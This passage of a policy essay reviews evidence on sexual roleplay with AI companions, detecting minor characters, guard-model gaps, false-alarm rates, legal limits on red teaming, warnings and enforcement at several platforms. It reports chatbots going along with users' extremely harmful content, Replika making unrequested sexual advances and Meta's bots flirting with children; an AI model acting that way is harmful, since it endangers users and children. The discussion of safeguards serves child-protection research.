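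Confidentiality is the hardest problem. People will admit to crimes only if they trust that nobody can identify them, but a researcher who learns that a child is in danger needs to know who is responsible. Woodlock and colleagues told the men in their survey not to give identifying details, because the researchers would have had to report any that indicated a child was at risk. A two-year study could let participants log in with a code that only they knew. But the researchers then could not check anyone's answers against police records, and if a participant wrote that he had abused a child last week, they could only urge him to get help.

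An independent board should see the trial's results as they arrive and end it if either half of the participants begins to view clearly more CSAM, or send more sexual messages to children, than the other. The board couldn't wait for a difference in contact offending, because dozens of children might be abused before the numbers were large enough to be convincing.

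## Does simulated violence against adults carry over to people?

Sexual fantasies about force are so common that a taste for nonconsent roleplay is a poor warning sign on its own. Bivona (2008), in *Women's erotic rape fantasies*, had 355 female undergraduates complete a checklist and keep a log of their sexual fantasies. Sixty-two percent reported having had a rape fantasy. The median among those women was about four a year, and 14 percent had one at least once a week. *The nature of women's rape fantasies*, which reports the same results, found that 45 percent of the fantasies were wholly erotic, 9 percent were wholly aversive and 46 percent were both, whereas earlier research had suggested that they were always entirely one or the other.

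Men have these fantasies too. The social psychologist Justin Lehmiller asked people whether they had ever fantasised about being forced to have sex. Sex and Psychology's *How Many People Have Fantasized About Forcing Sex On Others?* reports his figures for fantasies about forcing sex on someone else.

| Had ever fantasised about | Women | Men | Non-binary people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being forced to have sex | 61% | 54% | 68% |
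| Forcing someone else | 20% | 38% | 38% |

Only 4 percent of women and 7 percent of men often fantasised about forcing someone. Estimates vary with the sample and the question. PsyPost reports that in a survey of about 1,500 adults in Quebec, 10.8 percent of women had fantasised about forcing someone, about half Lehmiller's figure.

### Why a fantasy is not a wish

A woman who imagines a rape controls what happens in it, unlike a real victim. *Women's rape fantasies* tested three explanations for these fantasies. The data didn't support the explanation that imagining force lets a woman enjoy sex without feeling to blame for it. The best-supported explanation was openness to sexual experience in general. Women with more frequent rape fantasies also had more fantasies about consensual sex, and higher self-esteem.

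This reasoning is less reassuring about someone who imagines forcing another person. He also controls the story, but he could act on it against a real person's will. People sometimes act out their fantasies. In *Relationship Between Atypical Sexual Fantasies, Behavior, and Pornography Consumption*, 34 percent of men reported moderate or strong fantasies about dominating someone, and 27 percent reported matching behaviour. Partners often agree to domination, so these figures don't measure assault.

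*What exactly is an unusual sexual fantasy?* (Joyal, Cossette and Lapierre, 2015), the source of the Quebec figures, found that fantasies of submission and domination were linked. Many people who like one probably like the other, so a company that let users play only the victim would probably still have users who also like fantasies of domination. Joyal and colleagues suggest judging a fantasy by its effect rather than its content.

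### Violent pornography and sexual aggression

Most of the evidence comes from studies of pornography, not roleplay. *A Meta-Analysis of Pornography Consumption and Actual Acts of Sexual Aggression* (Wright, Tokunaga and Kraus, 2016) combined 22 studies from seven countries. People who used more pornography reported more sexual aggression, with a correlation of 0.28, which accounts for about 8 percent of the variation between people. The link was stronger for verbal than for physical aggression, and violent content may have strengthened it.

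Ferguson and Hartley (2020), in *Pornography and Sexual Aggression*, were more sceptical. According to UTSA (2020), Hartley's university, they examined more than 50 studies and found no link between nonviolent pornography and sexual aggression, and a weak link for violent pornography. Better-designed studies tended to find less of a link, and studies that cited the literature selectively tended to find more. In 2009 they had written that it was "time to discard the hypothesis" that pornography contributes to sexual assault, so their later finding on violent material is a partial concession.

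The two teams disagree mainly about what the correlation means. Wright and colleagues point out that experiments had already found effects on aggressive behaviour and attitudes. Ferguson and Hartley reply that the evidence can't show whether violent pornography causes aggression or aggressive men seek it out. They also found particularly weak evidence in studies that followed people over time, which are the most likely to detect a lasting effect. Their other argument, that sexual aggression has fallen where pornography has become more available, has the same weaknesses as the national comparisons of child abuse.

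Experiments can't settle the dispute because they measure only mild aggression in a laboratory. Burnay, Kepes and Bushman (2021), in *Effects of violent and nonviolent sexualized media*, combined 166 studies with more than 124,000 participants. In the experiments, "aggression" meant acts such as giving someone what the participant believed were electric shocks, or harassing someone over a computer. The experiments provide good evidence of cause for those acts, but the evidence on real sexual aggression, including rape, comes from surveys, which show only correlations.

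Burnay and colleagues found a correlation of 0.33 between violent sexualised media and aggressive behaviour, but only 0.15 with aggressive attitudes. Across all outcomes, the correlation was 0.21 for violent scenes without consent and 0.24 for violent scenes with it, although they had expected scenes without consent to have stronger effects. The difference between sexual and nonsexual violence was small (0.07) and may have been zero. These comparisons rest on few studies, but they give no reason to think that nonconsent roleplay is more dangerous than other violent fiction.

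### Men who are already at risk

The average effect can be small even if the effect on a few people is large. The psychologist Neil Malamuth has developed the confluence model since 1986 to explain which men become sexually aggressive. Its two main risk factors are hostile masculinity (a distrustful, hostile attitude towards women and a wish to dominate them) and impersonal sexuality (a preference for sex without commitment or closeness). Men with high levels of both are the most likely to assault someone.

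Pornography is a secondary factor in this model, like heavy drinking or friends who approve of assault. Malamuth (2018) concludes in *"Adding fuel to the fire"?* that it may add to the risk of assault only for men already predisposed to sexual aggression. Such men seek out violent material, which may then strengthen the tendency and push some of them past a "tipping point".

*The Confluence Model of Sexual Aggression* (Saqib and Davidson, 2023) reviews conflicting evidence on whether pornography use contributes to sexual aggression. In a representative sample of 2,927 men, heavy pornography use was associated with more sexual aggression among those who scored high on both of the model's main risk factors. But when researchers followed two groups of teenage boys in Croatia, they found that pornography use had no effect at any level of risk. Saqib and Davidson's own survey of 412 young men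 found more sexual aggression among those who used pornography to manage their moods, regardless of their other risk factors. That finding could matter for companion apps, which many people use for comfort.

Sex drive is another possible explanation. *The Role of Pornography Use in Intimate Partner Violence in Different-Sex Couples* cites a study in which sex drive accounted for effects that researchers had attributed to pornography.

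The link between violent pornography and sexual aggression may also depend on a man's friends. de Roos and Ferrando (2025), in *Moderating Effects on the Link between Violent Pornography and Sexual Aggression*, surveyed 677 students in the Netherlands, about 200 of them men. They asked students about their pornography use, any coercive sexual acts they had committed, and whether their three closest friends would agree with rape myths, such as the claim that women exaggerate the harm of rape. Men who watched violent pornography were more likely to have coerced someone, but not if their friends firmly rejected these myths. Among the other men, the link was stronger for those who thought pornography was realistic.

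Nearly half of the men reported some form of coercion, and about a third described acts that met the study's definition of rape. Those rates are so high that the sample may be unusual. The men were also surveyed only once, and de Roos and Ferrando warn that men already interested in violent sex probably seek out matching material.

### Whether playing is worse than watching

A roleplayer chooses what to do to the victim, so roleplay could have stronger effects than a film. Burnay and colleagues predicted this for video games, because players are more involved than viewers, but their data didn't support it. In studies of sexualised media without added violence, the correlation was 0.12 for games, 0.14 for print and 0.19 for film. However, there were only 16 samples for games, and too few studies of violent sexualised games to analyse separately. Unlike chatbots, most game characters also couldn't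 respond to whatever a player typed.

In *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, Lima and Morisseau (2025) find little evidence that people who abuse AI assistants go on to treat other people the same way. They draw a parallel with violent games, where researchers have largely reassessed the claim that playing makes people more violent.

### Evidence from chatbots

As of early December 2026, no known study has followed people who abuse AI companions to see how they later treat partners or strangers. No known study has followed users who play the victim either, though Character.AI's scenarios most often give users that role. Researchers have published a few surveys and some short experiments, but none tested nonconsent roleplay.

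In *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), an automated classifier found extremely harmful content in 27 percent of the companion-chatbot conversations that users had posted on Reddit. Users usually introduced this content, and the chatbots went along with it. People post the conversations they find striking, so the rate in ordinary use could be very different.

Pál, Zsido and Basler (2026), in *If it doesn't have a soul, it doesn't hurt?*, asked 289 people how often they insulted, threatened or made sexually offensive comments to chatbots. On a scale from 6 to 30, people who reported relatively little bullying, as bully or victim, averaged 7.0. The 25 people who reported a lot of both averaged 14.9. Some people evidently bring existing habits to the chatbot, but a one-time survey can't show whether the chatbot makes those habits worse. Pál and colleagues suspect that it does, because earlier research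 found that venting anger tends to increase later aggression. That research is evidence against the idea that abusing a chatbot is a safe outlet for rage, but it may not apply to the many people who write kidnapping stories without being angry at anyone.

Lima and Morisseau describe a study with a similar result for robots. People who were abusive towards robots also posted more abuse on Twitter, which the study attributed to antisocial personalities rather than to any effect of the robots.

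Experiments provide better evidence of causation, but they have tested much milder behaviour. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two experiments with 4,171 participants in total. Each participant played ten rounds of a game in which they could cooperate or act selfishly. Some believed their partner was a bot and others believed it was a person, but a simple program made the partner's choices in both cases. They then played ten rounds with a real stranger. In the first experiment, the odds of cooperating with the stranger were about half as high for participants who thought they had just played a bot.

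The partner's behaviour also affected how participants treated the stranger. Participants whose partner had always cooperated were more cooperative with the stranger than those whose partner had chosen at random, the opposite of what would be expected if an obliging partner, such as a compliant chatbot, taught people to exploit others. Partners who copied the participant's last move, and so punished selfishness, also led to more cooperation later. Harrell and Traeger found no sign that these effects differed between supposed bots and supposed people.

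*People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* found a similar effect after less than three minutes. Participants who thought they were working with an AI were more demanding, and then judged another person's work more harshly. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, call this kind of carry-over "norm leakage" and propose that repeated use could make it a habit. So far the evidence covers only short-term effects, and the experiments concern ordinary dealings with a bot, in which participants knew they were making real choices. A user who plays a kidnapper knows he is telling a story, which might limit what carries over.

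### What rule this supports

This evidence is too weak to justify banning nonconsent roleplay between fictional adults. Fantasies of nonconsent are widespread, the correlations are modest, and any harm from violent material probably falls mostly on the victims of men who were already dangerous. Those men can easily find violent pornography, so banning the roleplay might change little.

A small effect could still hurt many people. Suppose a million adults use such roleplay, one in twenty is a high-risk man, and the roleplay raises his chance of assaulting someone from 10 to 11 percent. Five hundred more men would commit an assault. Nobody knows whether the real number is close to that or zero. A company can't test its customers for hostile masculinity, but it can set conditions that barely inconvenience other users.

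An explicit opt-in has the best support. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) found that sexual misconduct was the most common kind of harassment by Replika, and that it often arose from roleplay. Unrequested sexual advances caused the outcry that led Replika's maker to shut down erotic roleplay in 2023. A stop command makes sense because many of these fantasies mix arousal with fear or disgust, and a scene can shift from one to the other. Age checks also have some support, since de Roos and Ferrando think pornography's apparent realism may matter more to people who have no sexual experience to compare it with.

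The rule against praising real abuse needs careful wording. In Burnay and colleagues' analysis, it made little difference whether the victim in a violent scene appeared to enjoy it (0.33) or not (0.30), though each figure comes from only six samples. These results give little support for banning every story in which a captive falls in love. The Dutch survey suggests that approval from friends may matter more. A companion app that tells a user, outside the story, that women secretly want to be raped could have the same influence as a friend who thinks so. A company should therefore forbid such remarks even if it allows stories in which a captive falls in love.

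### Carrying the findings over to minor characters

Malamuth argues that findings about adult material may apply to child material too. Researchers can't lawfully show child abuse material to volunteers, so there are no comparable experiments. He adds that child material is a form of nonconsenting pornography because a child can't consent. He also cites a study of male undergraduates in which hostility, antisocial traits and an interest in impersonal sex predicted a preference for both kinds of material.

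Existing risk probably also matters most in roleplay with minor characters, but the reassurance about ordinary users doesn't carry over. In the Quebec survey, between 30 and 60 percent of women reported fantasies with themes of submission, according to ScienceBlog, but fewer than 2.4 percent of the sample had sexual fantasies about children, according to PsyPost. People who seek out sexual roleplay with minor characters are therefore a much more selected group. They are probably far more likely than adults in general to be attracted to children, which is one of the main risk factors for abusing them. Even if this roleplay had the same effect on each person at risk as roleplay about adults, a larger share of its users would be at risk. The confluence model thus supports a stricter rule for minor characters, although the adult studies can't show how large the danger is.

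## Recognising a minor character and responding to the request

A stricter rule for minor characters works only if a system can tell which characters are minors. Most of the Character.AI descriptions that Kieserman and colleagues analysed gave no age, so a system often has to judge from how the character looks, talks and behaves.

### Why a character's age is hard to establish

A character's stated age does little to settle whether they are a minor, and courts in some countries already look past it. But most other clues are weak on their own. A character in a school may be a pupil or a 40-year-old teacher. Some adults are very short or have a learning disability, and some adult couples enjoy pretending that one of them is younger. A detector that treated every such trait as a sign of childhood would block love stories about many kinds of adults.

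A better test is whether someone reading the whole scene would picture a child, but readers won't always agree, because judging apparent age often takes interpretation. When Kieserman and colleagues coded descriptions by hand, they agreed more readily about obsessive attachment, which was indicated by words like "jealous", than about unequal power, which took more interpretation.

Many creators also put several people into one chatbot, such as a family or a school class. The same text can then include a romance between the parents and mentions of their children. A filter that looks for sexual language and a child in the same text will flag the scene, even though no child takes part in the romance.

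Characters can change age during a long story. Two adults who meet at a reunion become minors if the story goes back to their schooldays, and two teenagers become adults if it jumps ahead ten years. The system has to know how old each character is at the current point in the story, though the sentence that gives the age may be hundreds of messages back.

A chat can also break the rules when the character's description is harmless. A creator may describe a character only as a shy neighbour, without giving an age, and a user may then say the character is a child. If the operator removed the character, it would punish the creator for what the user wrote.

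### Four places to check

| What the system checks | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Character description | Characters whose creators openly present them as children | Anything that users add later |
| User's message | Direct requests, before the model answers | Requests that depend on earlier messages |
| System's answer | Sexual content that the model has produced, whoever started it | An age that someone gave much earlier |
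| Whole conversation | An age in one place and a sexual scene in another | Little in principle, but it costs more and can confuse past events with present ones |

Checking a character's description takes the least computation, because the operator runs the check once for each version of the character instead of once per message. It can also block a character before it is made public. Checking the user's message lets the system refuse before it writes anything, but whether a message such as "what happens next?" is a request for abuse depends on the story. Checking the system's answer protects users from sexual scenes they never asked for.

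A check must cover the whole conversation to reliably connect an age given on the first day with a scene written on the tenth. If a guard model rereads everything after each turn, it reads 20,100 turns in total over a 200-turn chat, instead of 200. Keeping a short record of each character's current age and adding it to every check would take less computation, but one mistake in the record would affect every later reply. Both designs require the operator to analyse more of a private conversation.

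These checks work best together. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes combining prompt checks, context-aware classifiers, and human experts who review a case only after a classifier flags it.

### What guard models screen for

The November 2026 paper *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* audited the published definitions of 174 categories from 17 sources, including guard models, child-safety benchmarks and a company policy. Thirty had no definition or were too vague to classify. Of the other 144, 104 describe what a model produces, 25 describe what a user intends, and 15 describe the user's own situation or the effect on the user. None of the 25 categories about intent came from a guard model; all came from Anthropic's usage policy or child-safety benchmarks.

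Some of the definitions fit roleplay poorly. Meta's Llama Guard screens for answers that "contain, describe, enable, encourage, or endorse" the sexual abuse of children. Read literally, this definition covers a survivor's account and a newspaper report. OpenAI's moderation tool screens for sexual content that includes someone under 18. Neither definition mentions apparent minors.

Google's ShieldGemma has one category for sexually explicit content and no separate one for minors, and Microsoft's Azure filter puts child exploitation in its general sexual category. A company that wants separate rules for minors and adults would therefore need another check to determine whether either filter had flagged a forbidden scene with a child or a permitted one between adults. The audit covered definitions and did not test accuracy, so a guard model may catch more or less than its definition suggests.

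The paper is mainly about children who are being hurt. None of the categories covers a user who reveals that someone is abusing them. In August 2026 the researchers sent five invented messages of this kind to six chatbots. All six recognised the harm when a child reported that a named friend was being abused and asked how to keep it secret. They did much worse when a child mentioned trouble at home in passing, for instance while asking for help with homework. None of the 30 responses included the open follow-up question that specialists in interviewing children recommend.

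A child may use roleplay to describe their own abuse as a story about somebody else. A filter that detects a minor and a sexual act will block the roleplay, and a strict operator may ban the child's account. Thorn's *As AI Becomes Part of Kids' Response to Online Harm* (2026) reports that children who had experienced an online sexual interaction were twice as likely to seek help from a chatbot as children who had been bullied online.

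Adding a detector for such messages wouldn't be enough. According to the paper, children complain about their parents all the time, so a sensitive detector would flag thousands of ordinary complaints. Existing classifiers block or refuse when a message is flagged, which is the wrong response to a child asking for help. Telling a parent could also alert the abuser.

### What happens in ten million sessions

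Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose a service has 10 million sessions and 1 in 1,000 breaks the rule on minor characters. The detector catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would correctly flag 9,500 sessions and wrongly flag 99,900.

| | In breach | Not in breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 99,900 | 109,400 |
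| Not flagged | 500 | 9,890,100 | 9,890,600 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only 8.7 percent of the flags are correct. The detector classifies nearly every session correctly, but so many sessions contain no breach that a 1 percent error rate produces more than ten false alarms for every breach detected.

The assumed rate of 1 in 1,000 is invented but plausible. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, found that roughly 1 in 1,000 searches on the British version of Pornhub triggered a warning about child abuse material. Some of the search terms were ambiguous, so the share of searches seeking such material may have been lower. The rate on a roleplay service could be higher or lower.

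The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how often sessions break the rule. On a site where one session in ten broke the rule, about 91 percent of the same detector's flags would be correct. A detector that works well on a site full of such characters could therefore perform badly on a general chatbot.

If the company banned everyone the detector flagged, most of the people it banned would have done nothing wrong. Frequent users would be at greatest risk. If the detector's errors were independent, someone with 300 innocent sessions in a year would have about a 95 percent chance of at least one false alarm. In practice they wouldn't be independent, because a crime novelist or a survivor writing about childhood would set off the detector repeatedly. Waiting for a second or third flag would therefore not protect these users much.

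Human review would remove many mistakes, but if each flag took five minutes, reviewers would need about 9,100 hours, or more than 1,100 eight-hour shifts, to get through all 109,400. They would also read many private conversations that broke no rule. They would still make mistakes, and if they upheld 2 percent of the false alarms, about 2,000 innocent people would lose their accounts, roughly one in six of everyone banned.

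Reducing false alarms would increase the share of flags that are correct more than catching the remaining breaches would. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of innocent sessions instead of 1 percent, nearly half of its flags would be correct. If it caught all 10,000 breaches but still wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent sessions, the share would rise only from 8.7 to 9.1 percent.

Companies have made progress in detecting abusive images. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its new image classifier would flag 48 percent fewer uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. One early partner's reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. Another partner said one in four flagged cases led to a ban.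 So even good image detectors need people to check their results, and none of these figures covers written roleplay.

### Why testing is legally risky

Companies could find more of these errors by attacking their own systems before offenders do, which is known as red teaming. For images, this is legally dangerous in the United States, because a tester who gets a model to produce an illegal picture has created that picture and may also possess it. OpenAI said in 2025 that red teaming with CSAM was illegal even if the material was simulated. The Anderegg decision does little to protect testers, because it left production open to prosecution.

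Text carries less legal risk for testers than images, because obtaining a written scene would mainly raise concerns under obscenity law. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (April 2026) asks federal policymakers for clear protections specifically for "good-faith image-based red teaming". But many roleplay services also generate pictures, and a test of the whole product can't easily leave them out.

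Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, wants Congress to create a legal exemption, or safe harbour, for responsible testing. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes the proposal. In a later essay, which Newser summarises, she compares it with the Justice Department's 2022 decision to protect good-faith cybersecurity researchers.

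One objection is that an offender could claim to be a tester. In response, OpenAI would limit the exemption to good-faith safety work and exclude negligent, reckless or unlawful conduct. A list of approved testers would be easier to enforce but could shut out independent researchers. An exemption also helps only companies that want to test, and Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, which supports changing the law, expresses doubt that xAI is much interested in making Grok safer.

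OpenAI backed a New York bill in 2025 to give this work clear legal protection, and in April 2026 it was still asking states to adopt safe harbours. A state exemption would not stop a federal prosecution. Britain's Crime and Policing Act already allows for such defences.

In July 2026, researchers announced a way to check generative models for malicious capabilities without prompting them to produce anything illegal, according to WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*. For roleplay, a company could write thousands of non-sexual character descriptions, ask a panel of readers how old each character seems, and compare their answers with the detector's. It could separately test whether the detector recognises sexual scenes between adults. Both tests would be lawful, but they could miss failures that appear only when the detector has to judge age and sexual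 content together.

### From refusal to a report

Because there are so many false alarms, the response should depend on how sure the company is that the flag is correct and how much a mistake would hurt the user. Weak evidence is enough for the system to decline the scene and offer to continue the story without it, since a wrongly flagged novelist loses only a paragraph. Ending the chat is harsher, because the user may lose a story that took months to write, but it makes sense if the user keeps steering the story back to the same scene.

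A ban needs stronger evidence, and normally a human reviewer and an appeal. Its protection is also limited, because some banned users open new accounts, according to OpenAI, and others may move to a service that doesn't monitor them. In 2025, the company said it banned users who tried to get its models to write fiction that sexualises minors, and reported them when apparent CSAM was involved. It had seen users upload CSAM as part of a fictional roleplay. A check on the text alone would miss the uploaded material, which is the most serious part of such a case.

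These reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit that passes them to the police. Federal law requires online providers to report apparent child pornography to NCMEC once they know about it. Since 2024, they must also report apparent child sex trafficking and apparent attempts to entice a child into sexual activity. Providers don't have to search for any of this. Because child pornography in this law means visual material, a written roleplay about an invented child doesn't by itself trigger the duty. A provider may choose to report evidence that someone is planning one of these crimes against a real child.

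A mistaken report can send police to an innocent person's home and take investigators away from children in danger. In its 2026 proposals, OpenAI recommends that a person review a case before the company reports it, and that reports about messages include enough of the chat to show what the messages mean. Context matters even more in roleplay, where a confession to a crime may be a line of dialogue. OpenAI also asks states to make it a crime to attempt to produce CSAM, even if the system blocks the request, which would make it more important to read prompts correctly.

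In November 2026, OpenAI added a milder, more gradual response than the immediate bans it had described a year earlier. ChatGPT now warns users who ask for material that sexualises children and directs them to specialist support, as Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reports. The company removes the conversation and suspends access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, but the support stays available. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, a permanent ban or a report to the authorities. Presumably the company still has to report uploads of real abuse material straight away, because the federal duty makes no exception for a first offence.

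### Do warnings and offers of help work?

The best evidence on warnings comes from Australian trials in which researchers built a working bodybuilding website as a decoy and advertised it to young men. The site carried an advertisement for "barely legal" pornography, meaning adults who look very young, because the researchers couldn't lawfully or ethically offer abuse material. Men who clicked the advertisement either went straight to the entrance of the supposed pornography site or saw a warning first. Those who tried to enter found no pornography.

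In the first trial, 73 percent of the men who saw no warning tried to enter, compared with 48 percent of those who read that viewing the material might be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest. The second trial offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman, and a warning reduced attempts to enter from 60 to 43 percent. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that reviews crime-prevention programmes, rates such warnings "Effective" based on these two trials.

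A warning can work without threatening the user. Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, randomly assigned 474 men to see no warning, a warning meant to deter them or one of two that encouraged them to seek help. Three quarters of the men who saw no warning tried to enter the site, compared with 35 to 47 percent in the three warning groups. This result supports pointing users towards help, which also does less harm to someone the system has flagged by mistake. But these men were seeking legal pornography out of curiosity or habit, and the trials didn't record whether they found it elsewhere.

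Warnings have had smaller effects on real searches for abuse material. In *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found that further searches for CSAM in the same session fell by 3.8 percentage points with new warning messages compared with the existing approach, and that 0.73 percent of people shown the new messages clicked through to a source of help.

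From early 2021, Pornhub showed a warning to users in Britain who entered a search term linked to child abuse. In March 2022, it added reThink, a chatbot with prewritten answers that directed people to Stop It Now, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's anonymous helpline. By August 2023, the chatbot had appeared about 2.8 million times and had led to 1,656 requests for information and 490 visits to the helpline's website. The helpline traced 68 calls and online chats, from 46 people, to the scheme.

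Those are tiny fractions, although the chatbot supplied around a fifth of the new visitors to the foundation's help pages. The effect on searches may matter more. Scanlan and colleagues compared the same month in three years:

| Month | What users saw | Share of searches that triggered it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning only | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Warning only, after the site switched off the chatbot | 0.088% |

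The pattern suggests that the chatbot deterred some searches. But the site changed the wording of the warning shortly before the last of these months, and the researchers had no data from before the first warning appeared.

Almost 82 percent of the sessions that triggered a warning had only one. Scanlan and colleagues interpret this as a possible sign that people stopped, but someone who typed an ambiguous phrase and never wanted abuse material would leave the same record. The evaluation also counted browser sessions instead of people, so a man who cleared his browser history and came back could look like two men who had each stopped. A small group kept searching no matter how many warnings they saw.

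None of these trials involved roleplay, but *Understanding and Deterring Online Child Grooming* (Wefers, Dieseth and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 14 men who had groomed children in online chats. Describing how they had started, some said they had treated the conversation as fantasy or roleplay and told themselves that the child wasn't real. Participants suggested warnings on chat sites as a deterrent, and one thought an intervention short of arrest would probably have stopped him. But some said their behaviour was so out of control that only an arrest could have stopped them. All 14 had received help from the charity that ran the study and knew it could identify them, which may have affected what they said.

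The men also said it helped to recognise the other person as a real child whom they were harming. A chatbot can't truthfully say that about an invented character in a roleplay. Its warning could instead mention the risk to real children if the behaviour moves beyond the chat, or just say that confidential help exists. OpenAI could test which message works best by showing users different versions at random and counting repeat attempts. This trial would avoid the main ethical problem with testing the outlet hypothesis, because ChatGPT would refuse the scene whichever warning a user saw.

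## What happened when platforms enforced their rules

In April 2021 the makers of the game AI Dungeon switched on a filter to stop players from generating sexual scenes involving children. By August they had dropped their plan to have staff read the private stories that the filter flagged, but they kept the ban. Since then, other companies have abruptly removed features, shut out young users or largely failed to enforce their written rules.

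### AI Dungeon: refusing a scene without investigating the player

In AI Dungeon, the player types an action and a language model continues the story. Latitude, the small Utah company behind the game, was then using OpenAI's GPT-3. *Wired* reported in May 2021 that OpenAI had noticed some players generating sexual stories about children and had told Latitude to act immediately.

The filter made obvious mistakes. Players complained that they couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop" without triggering a warning. Others objected to human review of flagged stories, because many people used the game to write private sexual fiction about adults. Around the same time, a security researcher disclosed an already fixed flaw that had let outsiders read players' stories. In a sample of about 188,000 stories, 31 percent contained words that suggested explicit sex. This keyword count shows how much lawful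 private writing an oversensitive filter could have sent to human reviewers, though it can't show how many of the stories involved children.

In August Latitude announced that its staff would no longer review unpublished single-player stories and that it wouldn't suspend anyone over them. The software would still stop the model from writing sexual content about minors, and the company would still moderate stories that players published.

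After the redesign, refusing a scene no longer led to an investigation of the person who asked for it. A player who set off a false alarm lost a few lines of story but kept their privacy and their account. But nobody at the company would notice if a private story contained signs that a real child was in danger. Latitude also published no figures on how many forbidden scenes the filter stopped, so the episode is better evidence about the harm from false alarms than about whether the filter worked.

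### Replika: removing a feature overnight

In February 2023, Luka removed erotic roleplay from its app Replika without warning, even for adults who were paying for it. Users had been complaining about sexual advances they hadn't asked for. That month, Italy's data protection authority also ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing the lack of age checks and the risks to children and emotionally fragile people.

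Many users said that their companion had turned cold or become someone else, and moderators of the main Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, found that posts became more negative after the change and that users described something close to mourning.

In late March, Luka let people who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version. Access to erotic roleplay therefore depended on when someone had signed up, so a 15-year-old who had lied about their age in January could regain it but a 40-year-old who joined in March could not. In 2025 the Italian authority fined Luka €5 million, partly because it still found the age checks inadequate.

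Most of what Luka removed was ordinary erotic roleplay between adults, so the reaction doesn't show how people would respond to losing abuse scenes. Users' distress doesn't prove that the restriction was wrong, but it gives companies a reason to announce changes in advance and to keep the rest of a companion's personality intact. A company can avoid causing this distress by settling its rules before launch, so that it never offers scenes it later has to remove.

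### What four companion apps were checking

On 16 October 2025, eSafety, the Australian regulator, required four companion services to explain how they had protected children from July to September. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, published in 2026, summarises their answers. eSafety ran no tests of its own, so the findings show only what the companies said they did. eSafety's category of child sexual exploitation material includes text and AI-generated images.

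| July to September 2025, worldwide | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed reports of child sexual exploitation material | 1,527 | 8 | 47 | 2 |
| Staff responsible for safety | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Checked users' prompts for requests for new material | All models | Some models | 56% of models, by keyword only | 67% of models |
| Checked models' output for new material | All relevant models | All except one that a partner hosted | No models | 50% of models |

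Character.AI had by far the most confirmed reports, although it also described the most thorough checks. It had over 20 million users and a huge library of public characters, so many people could come across one that broke the rules and report it. Nomi doesn't let users share characters, so if a user creates a sexualised child character, usually nobody else will see it and be able to report it.

Chub AI's count of 47 reports is even less informative. It includes no complaints from ordinary users and none about written characters, because every report came from "trusted flaggers" (people or organisations with recognised expertise) and concerned drawings. Yet Graphika found more than 10,000 chatbots labelled as sexualised minors on and around five platforms, including Chub AI.

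The two numbers come from different methods. Graphika searched for characters by their labels, whereas eSafety's figure includes only cases where someone objected and the company agreed. A count of labels misses characters whose creators avoid the obvious words, and it may include some that nobody has used. To estimate what share of a site's characters are sexualised minors, researchers would need a random sample, like the one Kieserman and colleagues drew for their study of Character.AI. No known study gives such an estimate for the sites with the loosest rules.

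Even Character.AI, the company with the most checks, was understaffed. Sixteen of its 37 safety staff were moderators, or about one for every 1.25 million users. The company banned or suspended users when its model produced new child sexual exploitation material in response to their prompts, but took no action if it detected only the request. A user whose request the filter blocked could therefore try again without penalty.

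Nomi suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly tried to generate such material. eSafety didn't consider this an appropriate response to unlawful material. Yet a year later, OpenAI introduced a suspension of only 24 hours for ChatGPT, although it comes with an offer of help and can lead to harsher penalties. Regulators and companies evidently haven't agreed on how severe a first response should be.

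Some of the companies changed their practices afterwards. eSafety says Character.AI introduced age checks for Australians in early 2026 and Nomi promised further checks. Chai ended free access to its chatbots in Australia, which may deter children who can't pay but doesn't verify anyone's age.

Chub AI withdrew from Australia by blocking users there on 1 October, two weeks before the formal notice went out, so earlier contact with the regulator or the approaching Australian rules may have prompted the decision. Before the block, its site had shown some Australians a message explaining how to get around its restrictions. The withdrawal affected few children. In a survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 0.4 percent (about eight) had ever used Chub AI.

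### When the written rule is the problem

Meta's chatbots raised a different issue because the company's internal standards permitted romantic conversation with children. A chatbot that flirted with a 13-year-old could have been following the rules. Permitting this failed to protect child users, and would have done so even if every character had been an adult. After removing the permission in August 2025, Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. In January 2026, it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

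### Character.AI and its young users

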